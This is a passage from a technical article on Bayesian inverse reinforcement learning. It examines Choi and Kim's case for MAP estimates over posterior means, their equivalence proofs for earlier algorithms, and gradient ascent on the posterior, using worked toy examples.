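| 1 | 0.25, 0.64 | 49% | s₁, s₂ |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.70 | 68% | none |
| 5 | 0.11, 0.71 | 81% | none |
| no limit | 0.09, 0.67 | 100% | none |

The mean enters the region at a β of about 1.6 and agrees with the expert above that value. With one demonstration per state, Choi and Kim's two results appear together only for β between roughly 1.1 and 1.2. At β = 1, the Gaussian priors give a mean of about 0.23 and 0.67, which leads to a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. These figures suggest that the example needs a low β, but they do not establish which value Choi and Kim used, because several demonstrations per state would change them.

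A β near 1 describes a very unreliable expert. Under the true reward, the Q-value of a₁ in s₁ exceeds that of a₂ by only 0.114. With β = 1, the modelled expert chooses a₁ there 53 per cent of the time, and chooses a₁ in all five states with probability 0.19. The learner therefore treats the choice of a₁ in s₁ as weak evidence, although the real expert never errs. β would have to be about 26 for the model to predict a₁ in s₁ with 95 per cent probability.

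Given such a posterior, it is reasonable to follow the policy that is optimal for the mean reward. At x = 0.25 and y = 0.64, staying in s₁ has an expected value of 2.45, while following the expert's policy from s₁ has an expected value of 1.87. The learner expects to gain by leaving the expert's path because, under the model, the expert often strays from the best one. A loss under one hand-picked reward also cannot refute Theorem 3, which concerns the average over the whole posterior.

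More demonstrations also bring the mean back into agreement with the expert. If the expert keeps choosing a₁ and β stays fixed, the posterior under the uniform prior concentrates around the corner x = 0, y = 1, and the mean moves there too. Alternatively, the learner can estimate β. When Choi and Kim did this in 2015 for experts who always act optimally, the estimate was much higher than 1 and the learned policies lost significantly less value. They concluded that accuracy is sensitive to the choice of β, but did not revisit the chain.

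### When the mean must agree with the expert

The last row of the table follows from the convexity of the reward optimality region. If the learner knows the expert's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal, the posterior lies entirely inside the region, and so does its mean. If the region has an interior, the mean lies there, away from the boundary where other policies tie with the expert's.

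Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, study this case. Their prior is Gaussian, and their likelihood is 1 if every observed action is optimal and 0 otherwise. The MAP estimate is therefore the reward closest to the prior mean among those that make every observed action optimal, with distance measured by the prior's covariance. Finding it means solving a convex quadratic programme, which standard software does efficiently.

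However, the MAP estimate can do worse than the posterior mean in this setting. The all-zero reward satisfies the constraints for any policy, as Qiao and Beling note. If the prior is centred on zero, this reward also has the highest density, so it is the MAP estimate and gives no guidance on how to act. In the chain, Gaussian priors centred on zero would give x = 0 and y = 0 in the limit of infinite β, while the posterior mean would still lie inside the triangle and lead to the expert's policy. Centring the prior elsewhere avoids the problem but requires some idea of the reward in advance.

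A finite β alone does not make the mean reward contradict the expert. Suppose the expert follows the Boltzmann model and the learner has enough data to determine the probability of every action in every state. These probabilities fix the differences between Q-values in each state, which are (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) for actions a and a′. Many rewards produce the same differences. Averaging these rewards preserves the differences, so the best action in each state under the mean reward is still the one the expert chooses most often.

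Lazzati and Metelli prove a result of this kind for three models of behaviour: an optimal expert, a Boltzmann expert, and one who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Under priors that favour no policy over another, they show that planning with the mean of all consistent rewards gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward, provided that the environment stays the same and the model of behaviour is correct. For a Boltzmann expert who visits every state, the mean has a simple form after rescaling:

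r(s, a) = log [π(a|s) / max_a′ π(a′|s)].

The action the expert chooses most often in each state has a reward of 0, and all others have negative rewards. In the chain with β = 1, a learner given the exact probability that the expert chooses a₁ in s₁, 53 per cent, would assign 0 to a₁ and about −0.11 to a₂. It would therefore choose a₁, even though the expert often does not. Choi and Kim's learner fails because the combination of a low β and few demonstrations leaves these probabilities uncertain.

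### The MAP estimate can contradict the expert too

Choi and Kim show that the number of inconsistent rewards does not affect the MAP estimate, but their argument does not guarantee that the estimate is consistent with the demonstrations.

Suppose a woman values a bun at 0.2 and a coffee at some unknown θ between 0 and 1. On Monday she takes a bun instead of a coffee. On Tuesday somebody offers her three coffees or nothing, and she takes the coffees, which are worth 3θ to her. Both choices are optimal only if θ is at most 0.2. With β = 1, the likelihood is

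P(D | θ) = 1/(1 + exp(θ − 0.2)) × 1/(1 + exp(−3θ)).

The first factor falls as θ grows, but the second rises faster at small θ. The product peaks at about θ = 0.48, which is the MAP estimate under a uniform prior. The posterior mean is about 0.50. A learner who uses either estimate takes the coffee on Monday, although the woman took the bun.

The MAP estimate contradicts Monday's choice because doing so gives Tuesday's a higher probability. This cannot happen in the chain, because the changes in x and y that make a₁ more likely in one state never make it less likely in another. The chain is therefore a favourable case for the MAP estimate. When the demonstrations favour different rewards and β is low, either estimate may contradict some of them.

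### Two boxes and a sure reward

The mean can also contradict an expert who never errs, if the learner does not see all her choices. Suppose the expert can take a sure reward of 0.9 or go through a door into a room where she can open one of two boxes. One box holds a reward of 1 and the other holds 0. The expert knows which is which, but the learner considers both arrangements equally likely. The learner sees the expert decline the 0.9 and go through the door, but not which box the expert opens. The episode is short enough to ignore discounting.

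The expert's choice of the door is optimal under either arrangement, so the posterior still gives probability 0.5 to each of the reward functions (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each pair lists the boxes' rewards in order. The posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5). Under this mean reward, the room is worth 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the 0.9 instead. The expert would reject this policy under both reward functions that the learner considers possible.

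Taking the sure reward is still the right policy for the learner, because it gives her 0.9. If she copies the expert's choice of the door and then guesses which box to open, her expected reward is 0.5, which is 0.4 less. Both reward functions are MAP estimates here, and a learner who picks one of them goes through the door, opens the box with the higher reward under that function and also has an expected reward of 0.5.

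The convexity argument fails because the demonstrations do not reveal a complete policy. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards in the boxes. "Door, then box 1" is optimal if r₁ is at least 0.9 and at least r₂. "Door, then box 2" is optimal if r₂ is at least 0.9 and at least r₁. Each condition describes a convex region. But the demonstrations show only the choice of the door, which implies only that at least one box holds 0.9 or more. The rewards that satisfy this form an L-shaped set in the plane, and the midpoint between a point in one arm and a point in the other can lie outside it.

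Gaps in the demonstrations matter only in states that the expert would enter. If the learner knows what the expert does in every state her policy can reach, the expected value of that policy from the start is a fixed linear function of the reward. The policy is optimal when this value is at least that of every alternative. These conditions are again linear inequalities, so the consistent rewards form a convex set that contains their mean. In the example, the expert does enter the room, but the learner does not observe her choice there.

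*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows et al., 2024) analyses a problem similar to the two boxes. Behind one door is gold, with a reward of 10, and behind another is a tiger, with a reward of −100. The expert knows where the tiger is and goes straight to the gold. A learner that doesn't know this sees the expert open each door about half of the time. If it imitates the expert by choosing at random, its expected return is −45γ, or −40.5 when γ is 0.9. The learner could instead listen at the doors first, which has a reward of −1. If listening always reveals the tiger, the return is 10γ − 1, or 8 for the same γ.

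Here the learner is uncertain about the environment, because she does not know where each door leads. But as in the two-box example, the expert's knowledge makes her behaviour a bad guide for somebody who lacks it. Vuorio and colleagues' learner plans with the mean reward, but her policy may depend on what she has observed so far, so she can take the value of listening into account. The learner can't infer the penalty for listening from the demonstrations, because the expert never listens, so Vuorio and colleagues supply it as a prior. In their experiments, the learner listened for longer when the prior gave listening a smaller penalty, and she never opened a door when listening was as rewarding as the gold. They also had to specify in advance which states are safe to explore.

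### Errors and sensible hedging

The mean reward contradicts the expert in both the chain and the boxes, but for different reasons. In the chain, the disagreement is an error if the expert is optimal. The learner has seen the expert's action in every state and could copy the whole policy, which is optimal under the expert's reward, whatever that reward is. She departs from it because her likelihood allows for mistakes that the expert does not make. A better β or more data removes the disagreement.

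In the boxes example, a better model of the expert would not remove the disagreement. The likelihood is already correct and the expert is perfectly rational, but the expert knew which box holds the reward and the learner does not. She cannot copy the choice that made the door worthwhile, so she hedges. The disagreement disappears only if she learns which box to open.

The same action in s₁ can be an error or a sensible hedge, depending on how reliable the expert is, and the learner can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If the expert in the chain erred as often as β = 1 implies, and the prior was accurate, the learner would do better on average by departing from the demonstrations. She would lose under some rewards, including the one in the example, but gain more under others.

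*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her orders literally. It also examines how the robot's performance degrades when it has the wrong model of her rationality or of the features she cares about. The paper suggests that a robot should decide intelligently when to obey, but lean towards obedience. For IRL, this supports checking β and the prior before acting on a disagreement between the mean policy and the expert.

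The boxes example is also a reason not to measure a policy's quality by counting its disagreements with the expert, since the mean policy mispredicts the expert's first action but has the higher expected value. Choi and Kim make this point in 2015, when they compare the share of the expert's actions that a learned policy fails to predict with the policy loss. They generally prefer the policy loss, because the share of wrong predictions does not reflect how bad each wrong action is.

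### How later work repeated the objection

Several later authors have presented the objection as an established result. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Choi and Kim with showing that the posterior mean "may not be a good idea", and repeats their explanation about infinitely many inconsistent rewards almost word for word. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same sentences to describe Bayesian IRL. But they train an ensemble of reward functions that approximates the posterior instead of using the MAP estimate, because they want to know how confident the learner is before it flags somebody's behaviour as abnormal.

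*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) states that MAP inference "has been shown to be more accurate" because it uses the prior. This is a reason to prefer the MAP estimate to maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior, but not to the posterior mean, which uses the same prior.

Other accounts favor neither estimate. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) introduces MAP inference as an alternative to the posterior mean, without repeating the argument against the mean. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists both as options for a learner who has already drawn samples from the posterior.

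## Proofs that earlier algorithms compute MAP estimates

Choi and Kim's second argument for the MAP estimate is more general than the one based on the chain of five states. They claim that most earlier IRL algorithms compute MAP estimates, although their inventors did not describe them in Bayesian terms. Choi and Kim stated this as a theorem about five algorithms in 2011 and included the proofs in an appendix in 2015. Ramachandran and Amir had already announced a similar result for a sixth algorithm in 2007.

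### From an objective to a posterior

Many IRL algorithms choose among the candidate rewards by maximising an objective with two parts. One part, f(D; R), measures how well the reward R fits the demonstrations D. The other is a penalty g(R) on rewards that the designer considers implausible. The algorithm then maximises

f(D; R) − λg(R),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The MAP estimate maximises log P(D | R) + log P(R), which also has two parts. To make the two problems the same, Choi and Kim replace the Boltzmann likelihood with the general form

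P(D | R) ∝ exp(βf(D; R))

and choose a prior proportional to exp(−βλg(R)). The log posterior is then β[f(D; R) − λg(R)] plus a constant, and multiplying an objective by a positive β does not move its maximum. An algorithm with no penalty corresponds to a uniform prior. In this general form β only scales f, so it need not describe how reliably the expert acts.

The table lists the f and the prior that Choi and Kim assign to each of the five algorithms. V̂_E(R) is the average discounted reward of the demonstrated trajectories under R, V∗(R) is the value of an optimal policy, and π_R is an optimal policy for R.

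| Algorithm | Measure of fit f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | V̂_E(R) − V∗(R) | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning without its loss term | V̂_E(R) − V∗(R), or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL | smallest advantage of π_R over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | minus the squared distance between the policies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | log probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

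The table omits Abbeel and Ng's 2004 apprenticeship learning algorithm, which Choi and Kim discuss in their introduction, and the two algorithms that Ng and Russell designed for a fully known policy. The 2015 version of the theorem explicitly restricts the equivalence to exact solutions, since a program that stops at a local maximum of the objective has not found the MAP estimate.

### Algorithms that compare values

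The last of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* needs only sampled trajectories. In Choi and Kim's formulation, it searches for the reward that maximises V̂_E(R) − V∗(R). A uniform prior only adds a constant to this objective, so the same reward is also the MAP estimate.

However, this MAP estimate is not unique. If V̂_E(R) is the exact value of the expert's policy, the difference V̂_E(R) − V∗(R) is at most zero, and it equals zero whenever the expert's policy is optimal for R. The MAP estimates are therefore all the rewards in the reward optimality region. In the flat with the kitchen and the balcony, these are all pairs of rewards with b at least as high as k, including b = k = 0.

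Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, do add a penalty. They wanted a mobile robot to learn from example paths across a map. Each cell of the map has features such as slope and vegetation, and the algorithm learns weights w for which the best path resembles the example. It demands that the example path beat every other path by a margin, and the margin is larger for paths that differ more from the example. A loss function measures this difference, for instance by counting the states on a path that the teacher did not visit. For a single map, up to a constant weight on the first term, the algorithm minimises

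[max_μ (w·Fμ + l·μ) − w·Fμ_E]^q + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The vector μ lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, and μ_E lists the same counts for the example. F contains the features, l contains the losses, and q is 1 or 2.

Setting l to zero turns the expression in square brackets into V∗(w) − V̂_E(w). To recover this objective from a posterior, take q = 1 and give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ². The log prior is −‖w‖²/2σ² plus a constant, so the MAP estimate maximises

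β[V̂_E(w) − V∗(w)] − ‖w‖²/2σ².

Dividing by −β turns this into the problem of minimising

V∗(w) − V̂_E(w) + ‖w‖²/(2βσ²),

which is the maximum margin objective with λ = 1/(βσ²). A strong penalty thus corresponds to a narrow prior or to a likelihood that gives little weight to the demonstrations.

The case q = 2 needs a correction. Choi and Kim set f to the square of V̂_E − V∗, but a square is never negative, so maximising it favours a bad fit. Their proof changes the sign of this term in its last step, which is valid only for q = 1. The result also holds for q = 2 if f = −(V∗ − V̂_E)².

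The Bayesian reading also covers some extensions of the algorithm. Ratliff and colleagues suggest that a designer who already has an estimate of w could penalise the distance from that estimate instead of from zero, which is equivalent to moving the centre of the Gaussian prior to the estimate. They also allow hard constraints, such as requiring one area to have at least twice the cost of another, which correspond to a prior that is zero wherever w violates them.

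MWAL, an algorithm by Syed and Schapire, treats apprenticeship learning as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent who wants her to do badly picks the feature weights, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage over the expert is smallest. The learner therefore maximises

min_i [V_i(π) − V̂_E,i],

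where V_i(π) is the expected discounted amount of feature i under her policy and V̂_E,i is the amount in the demonstrations. Choi and Kim's f is this same quantity, evaluated for an optimal policy under R.

Their proof assumes that the learner's best policy in the game is the optimal policy that R induces. This can fail when several policies are optimal for R. Suppose the features are visits to the park and visits to the bakery, and an expert who makes one visit a day divides her days equally between them. A learner who always goes to the park makes half a bakery visit a day fewer than the expert. Her best policy in the game is to toss a coin each day, which avoids any expected shortfall. With equal weights on the two features, the coin toss, "always park" and "always bakery" are all optimal, so the value of f at these weights depends on which optimal policy the solver returns. Choi and Kim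 define policies as deterministic, and no deterministic policy that depends only on the state matches the coin toss here. The theorem therefore needs randomised policies and a suitable rule for breaking ties.

### Algorithms that compare behaviour

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, work they first presented in 2007, fit the expert's policy directly. For each candidate reward, they compute the optimal Q-values and convert them into a Boltzmann policy J(s, a; R). They then minimise

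Σ_s μ̂(s) Σ_a [J(s, a; R) − π̂_E(s, a)]²,

where μ̂(s) is the share of the expert's time in state s and π̂_E(s, a) is the share of her visits to s in which she took action a. With f equal to minus this sum and a uniform prior, the minimum is the MAP estimate.

Choi and Kim's two papers define f slightly differently. In 2011 they weight the squared differences by state, as Neu and Szepesvári do, but in 2015 they weight them by how often the expert took each action in each state, so an action she never took has zero weight. If the expert always takes the first of three actions and J gives it probability 0.6, the 2011 weights make it best to split the remaining 0.4 equally between the other two, while the 2015 weights make every split equally good. The two versions agree whenever some reward reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly, because both sums are then zero.

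The Boltzmann likelihood also reaches its maximum at such a reward, provided that both methods use the same β. Policy matching is thus closely related to Bayesian IRL, but it measures errors by squared distance instead of log probability. It also avoids the zero reward, which Neu and Szepesvári point out is always a solution to IRL. The Boltzmann policy for that reward chooses all actions equally often, so it fits a consistent expert badly.

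Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, fits a probability distribution p over whole trajectories. Let μ(ξ) be the vector of feature counts along a trajectory ξ. The expected feature counts under p must equal μ̄, the average counts in the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the learner chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ), because it assumes nothing beyond the observed averages.

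The derivation is simplest in a deterministic environment with finitely many trajectories. Introduce a multiplier w for the feature condition and a multiplier ν for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative of the resulting expression with respect to p(ξ) to zero gives

−log p(ξ) − 1 + w·μ(ξ) + ν = 0, and therefore p(ξ) = exp(w·μ(ξ)) / Z(w).

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·μ(ξ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers w act as reward weights, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

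It remains to find w. The log likelihood of M demonstrated trajectories is

M[w·μ̄ − log Z(w)],

and its gradient is M times the difference between μ̄ and the expected feature counts under p. The gradient is zero exactly when the two agree, which is the original condition. Since log Z is convex, the log likelihood is concave, and any such point is a global maximum. The maximum entropy weights are therefore maximum likelihood weights. A uniform prior adds a constant to the log likelihood, so they are also MAP estimates, as long as they lie within the range that the prior allows.

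The maximum entropy likelihood can differ from the Boltzmann likelihood even when all routes have equal rewards. Suppose a walker can reach the park by the main road or by either of two lanes through the old town, and all three routes give her the same reward. The maximum entropy model gives each route probability 1/3, so she enters the old town with probability 2/3. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on its Q-value, which here is the reward of the best route that starts with that action. The two Q-values at the first junction are equal, so she enters the old town with probability 1/2.

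### The zero reward and the missing loss term

Choi and Kim's theorem covers maximum margin planning only without its loss term, and this omission matters. If V̂_E is the exact value of the expert's policy, f is never positive and reaches its maximum of zero at w = 0, where the Gaussian prior is also highest. The zero reward is therefore the only MAP estimate, whatever the expert does, as in Qiao and Beling's model with a prior centred on zero.

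The MAP estimate is nonzero only if V̂_E(w) exceeds V∗(w) for some w, which can happen because of sampling noise. Suppose a machine gives out coffee or tea with equal probability, and a woman can press its button or walk past for a reward of 0. Let c and t be her rewards for coffee and tea. If she presses the button ten times and gets five coffees, V̂_E is (c + t)/2, which never exceeds the optimal value, so the MAP estimate is c = t = 0. If she gets seven coffees, V̂_E is 0.7c + 0.3t, and with λ = 1 the estimate is c = 0.2 and t = −0.2. This estimate implies that she likes coffee and dislikes tea, although she only decided to press the button and the drink was random.

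With the loss term, the algorithm produces a sensible estimate from the same data. If walking past has a loss of 1, and λ and q are still 1, the estimate is c = t = 0.5 after five coffees, and c = 0.7 and t = 0.3 after seven. In both cases pressing the button is worth 0.5, which is better than walking past. The loss term has this effect because the objective now penalises the zero reward for giving the expert's choice no margin over the alternative.

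Finite demonstrations can also make V̂_E exceed V∗. Choi and Kim sum the expert's rewards over H steps but define V∗ over an infinite horizon. With H = 50 and γ = 0.99, a constant reward of −1 gives V̂_E = −39.5 and V∗ = −100, so f = 60.5. As written, the objective then ranks a constant negative reward above the zero reward, although all policies have equal value under either one. An implementation can avoid this by computing both values over the same number of steps.

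Choi and Kim did not have to exclude the loss term. Their general likelihood accepts any function of the demonstrations and the reward, including

f = V̂_E(w) − max_μ (w·Fμ + l·μ).

With this f and q = 1, the complete algorithm also computes a MAP estimate. This extension is easy, which suggests that the framework places few restrictions on which functions can be used as the likelihood.

### Likelihoods that are not probabilities

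Unlike the Boltzmann likelihood, exp(βf) usually does not add up to 1 over all possible demonstrations. To turn it into a probability, one has to divide by

Z(R) = Σ_D exp(βf(D; R)),

where the sum runs over all demonstrations that the expert could have given. The log likelihood is then βf(D; R) − log Z(R). Choi and Kim's proofs omit the second term, which is harmless only if Z(R) is the same for every reward.

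A single choice shows the difference. A woman can take a coffee, which is worth θ to her, or take nothing, which is worth 0. Under the value-gap measure V̂_E − V∗, f is θ − max(θ, 0) if she takes the coffee and −max(θ, 0) if she doesn't. Adding the two exponentials gives

Z(θ) = 1 + exp(−β|θ|),

which is 2 at θ = 0 and falls towards 1 as θ moves away from zero. Dividing by Z(θ) gives the coffee a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is the Boltzmann likelihood.

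Suppose she takes the coffee, β is 1, and θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the division, the likelihood lacks its normalising term, so the MAP estimate is θ = 0 and the learner infers nothing from the choice. With the division, the estimate is about 0.40.

An unnormalised likelihood can also be read as a normalised one with a different prior, because exp(βf)P(R) equals exp(βf)/Z(R) multiplied by Z(R)P(R). An algorithm that Choi and Kim list with a uniform prior is therefore a MAP estimator for a normalised likelihood and a prior proportional to Z(R). In the coffee example, this implicit prior is twice as dense at θ = 0 as at very large values of θ, so it gives more weight to small rewards even though the listed prior is uniform.

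This matters more for some algorithms than for others. The maximum entropy likelihood includes its own normalising term Z(w), so it is a genuine probability. The policy matching likelihood resembles a model in which the observed frequencies equal J plus Gaussian noise, although real frequencies cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1. The oddest case is MWAL, whose f, for a given reward, is largest when the demonstrations contain as little as possible of every feature. "Likelihood" is a misleading name for this f, because if exp(βf) were a probability, it would describe an expert who usually performs badly. This is not a fault in the algorithm, since Choi and Kim describe its aim as improving on an expert who may be suboptimal.

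### Ramachandran and Amir's earlier theorem

In their Theorem 2, Ramachandran and Amir make the related claim that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate for Ramachandran and Amir's model with a Laplacian prior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. They omit the proof for lack of space.

For a fully known policy, Ng and Russell choose the reward by linear programming. They maximise the sum, over all states, of the gap between the Q-value of the expert's action and that of the next best action, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The constraints keep the reward inside the reward optimality region and every state's reward between −Rmax and Rmax. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the penalty as a way to encourage rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

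Parts of the theorem are easy to confirm. The log of a Laplacian prior is −Σ|R(s)|/τ plus a constant, which has the same form as the penalty. The bounds on the rewards correspond to truncating the prior at ±Rmax, and the optimality constraints correspond to an expert who never errs. The gaps in Q-value between actions are harder to account for, because the Q-values of the other actions enter the likelihood only through the normalising term, which Ramachandran and Amir treat as a constant.

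The flat is a counterexample. Let the rewards lie between −1 and 1. The gap between the expert's action and the alternative is 0.9(b − k) in both rooms, so the linear programme maximises

1.8(b − k) − λ(|b| + |k|).

For any λ below 1.8 the solution is b = 1 and k = −1, and for any λ above 1.8 it is the zero reward. In Ramachandran and Amir's formula, the Q-values of the expert's two actions are k + 9b and 10b. Within the reward optimality region, the MAP estimate therefore maximises

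β(k + 19b) − (|b| + |k|)/τ.

With β = 1 and τ = 2, the maximum over all allowed rewards is b = k = 1, which favours neither room. Narrowing the prior can reduce k to 0, and narrowing it far enough reduces both rewards to 0, but it never makes k negative. The two methods can agree only on the zero reward.

Restoring the normalising term brings the MAP estimate closer to the linear programme's solution. With β = 1 and τ = 2, the difference b − k is about 1.06 under the MAP estimate and 2 under the linear programme. Both lead to the balcony. For τ above about 3.9, the prior is so wide that the MAP estimate lies at the bounds and coincides with the programme's solution. Below that value, the MAP difference shrinks gradually as the prior narrows, whereas the programme's solution jumps from the bounds to zero.

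But the theorem assumes an optimal expert, which corresponds to a very high β, and the agreement disappears at such values. At β = 100 and τ = 2, the reward difference in the MAP estimate is only 0.065. A tiny difference in reward is enough to explain a highly reliable expert's behaviour, and the prior favours the smallest rewards that suffice. Ng and Russell included the gaps to prevent this kind of answer.

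The two objectives can match in the opposite limit, when β is so small that β times every gap is far below 1. The normalised log likelihood then grows in proportion to the gap between the expert's action and the average of all actions. With two actions, this is half the gap to the alternative, so the objectives agree for a suitable λ. With more actions, the likelihood depends on all of them and not just the next best one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present the programme with a sum over all other actions, and that version matches the likelihood for small β. However, a small β describes an expert who acts almost at random, so the learner would have to impose the optimality constraints separately.

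Theorem 2 also becomes true if the model is changed. If f is Ng and Russell's sum of gaps inside the reward optimality region and minus infinity outside it, the programme computes the MAP estimate for the likelihood exp(βf) with a Laplacian prior. This result holds in Choi and Kim's framework, which allows any f, but it does not show that the programme is a special case of Ramachandran and Amir's model.

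### The equivalences and the posterior mean

The theorem helps designers build algorithms because it separates the measure of fit from the preference over rewards, so they can change one and keep the other. For example, Choi and Kim combine a Gaussian prior with the fit term of policy matching and, separately, with that of maximum entropy IRL, which gives two new methods.

These proofs do not help to decide between the MAP estimate and the posterior mean, because the algorithms determine where the posterior peaks but not the rest of its shape. In maximum margin planning, λ determines only the product βσ². A posterior with β = 1 and σ² = 1 peaks at the same reward as one with β = 100 and σ² = 0.01, but the second is much more concentrated, and the two generally have different means. As β grows with βσ² fixed, the posterior contracts around its peak and its mean converges to the MAP estimate,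 so the same algorithm could also be described as computing a posterior mean in the limit of large β.

The general likelihood allows the posterior mean to count as a MAP estimate. Let m(D) be the posterior mean under Ramachandran and Amir's model, and define f(D; R) = −‖R − m(D)‖². With a uniform prior, exp(βf) is highest at R = m(D), so the "MAP estimate" is the posterior mean. The example is contrived, but it satisfies the same formal conditions as the five algorithms, as does any method that picks a reward by maximising some function of the demonstrations and the reward. Earlier researchers designed their algorithms to maximise objectives, but this doesn't affect Theorem 3 or the argument about expected loss.

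### A prior on the prior

The 2011 framework requires the user to choose β and the parameters of the prior. In 2015, Choi and Kim extended it with a hierarchical model that treats these quantities as unknown and gives them their own priors. The model uses the Boltzmann likelihood and a Gaussian prior for each reward weight.

The rationality coefficient β has a gamma prior. In all of Choi and Kim's experiments, this prior's density is e^(−β), which has a mean of 1 and decreases from its peak at zero. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with unknown mean and precision (the inverse of the variance). The mean and precision have a joint normal-gamma prior, a standard choice that lets us integrate them out exactly.

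With Choi and Kim's settings, the integration leaves a prior for each weight r with density proportional to

(1 + r²/4)^(−3/2).

This is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Between r = 0 and r = 5, the log density falls by 12.5 under a Gaussian with variance 1, but by only about 3 under the hierarchical prior. The hierarchical prior therefore does little to shrink a large weight that the demonstrations support. But because every weight has its own mean and precision, evidence about one weight does not change the prior on another. In this respect, the hierarchy is equivalent to choosing a single heavy-tailed prior in advance.

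The learner then maximises the joint posterior over the weights and β. The demonstrations determine only the product of the weights and β, so the split between them depends on the priors. A fully Bayesian learner would instead average over β, which may give a different estimate of the weights.

Estimating β also requires a normalised likelihood. If the learner used exp(βf) with the exact value gap as f, f would never be positive. The best estimate of β would then be zero for any reward that does not fit perfectly, because setting β to zero removes the penalty for the imperfect fit. The Boltzmann likelihood does not have this problem, because a higher β raises the probability of choices with the highest Q-value.

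## Finding the MAP reward by gradient ascent

The MAP estimate is the reward function that maximizes the posterior density, so a learner can look for it by gradient ascent. She starts from some reward function, finds the direction in which the log posterior rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. This requires the posterior to have a gradient, which is not obvious, because the likelihood depends on the reward through Q∗, and the optimal policy behind Q∗ can change abruptly as the reward changes.

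### The shape of the optimal value

Since the value of a fixed policy is w(s, π)·R, with w counting discounted visits, the optimal value is a maximum over policies:

V∗(s, R) = max_π w(s, π)·R.

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so V∗ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the reward, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. Convexity means that the optimal value for the average of two rewards is at most the average of their optimal values. This is because the average reward is evaluated under a single policy, whereas each of the two rewards can have its own best policy. Q∗ adds an immediate reward to a discounted average of V∗, so it is also piecewise linear and convex.

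In the flat, the optimal value for a person who starts in the kitchen is max(10k, k + 9b). The gradient with respect to (k, b) is (1, 9) when b is above k and (10, 0) when b is below k. Its entries are the discounted hours she spends in each room. The linear pieces of V∗ are therefore the reward optimality regions.

On the boundary b = k the two policies tie and V∗ has a kink, so it has no gradient there. But (1, 9), (10, 0) and all their weighted averages are subgradients, meaning slopes of planes that touch V∗ at that point and never rise above it. The boundaries take up no volume in the space of rewards, so V∗ and Q∗ are differentiable almost everywhere. Choi and Kim prove this from the optimality regions. Inside the region of π, the gradient of V∗ is the matrix (I − γT_π)⁻¹E_π, where E_π selects the rewards for the actions that π takes.

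Neu and Szepesvári had reached the same conclusion with a different argument, which also covers rewards that are not linear in the parameters. If a change in the parameters alters each reward by at most ε, it alters each Q∗ by at most ε/(1 − γ). By Rademacher's theorem, a function whose slope is bounded in this way has a gradient almost everywhere. They also show that the gradient solves an equation like Bellman's, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward and the optimal policy held fixed. With linear features, the derivative of Q∗(s, a) with respect to the weight w_i is therefore the discounted amount of feature i that the agent can expect after taking a in s.

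### One step of the search

The log of the Boltzmann likelihood is a sum over observations of βQ∗(sᵢ, aᵢ) − log Σ_a exp(βQ∗(sᵢ, a)). Differentiating this and adding the prior gives

∇ log P(R | D) = β Σᵢ [∇Q∗(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Σ_a π(a | sᵢ)∇Q∗(sᵢ, a)] + ∇ log P(R),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a under the Boltzmann model. Each bracket compares the observed action with the average action that the model predicts. The step increases the rewards that the expert's action leads to more often than the average action does. For a Gaussian prior with mean μ and variance σ², the last term is −(R − μ)/σ², which pulls the reward back towards μ.

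This example reuses the two observations in the flat, with β = 1 and Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The search starts at k = 0.5 and b = 0, where the best policy is to live in the kitchen.

| Action | Q∗ | Gradient of Q∗ in (k, b) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: leave (observed) | 4.55 | 9.1, 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Kitchen: stay | 5.00 | 10, 0 | 0.61 |
| Balcony: stay (observed) | 4.05 | 8.1, 1.9 | 0.39 |
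| Balcony: leave | 4.50 | 9, 1 | 0.61 |

For the kitchen, the bracket is 0.61 × (9.1 − 10, 0.9 − 0), or (−0.55, 0.55). The bracket for the balcony is the same. The prior adds (−0.5, 0), so the whole gradient is (−1.60, 1.10). With a step size of 0.2, the new reward is k = 0.18 and b = 0.22. The log posterior, up to a constant, rises from −2.01 to −1.39, and the balcony now has the higher reward. Further steps lead to the MAP estimate, k = −0.51 and b = 0.51.

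Choi and Kim's 2011 update uses the gradient of the posterior instead of the gradient of its logarithm. The two gradients point in the same direction, because ∇ log P = ∇P/P. But the posterior contains a product of one probability per observation, and with several hundred observations this product becomes so small that the steps must be rescaled.

### Choi and Kim's algorithm

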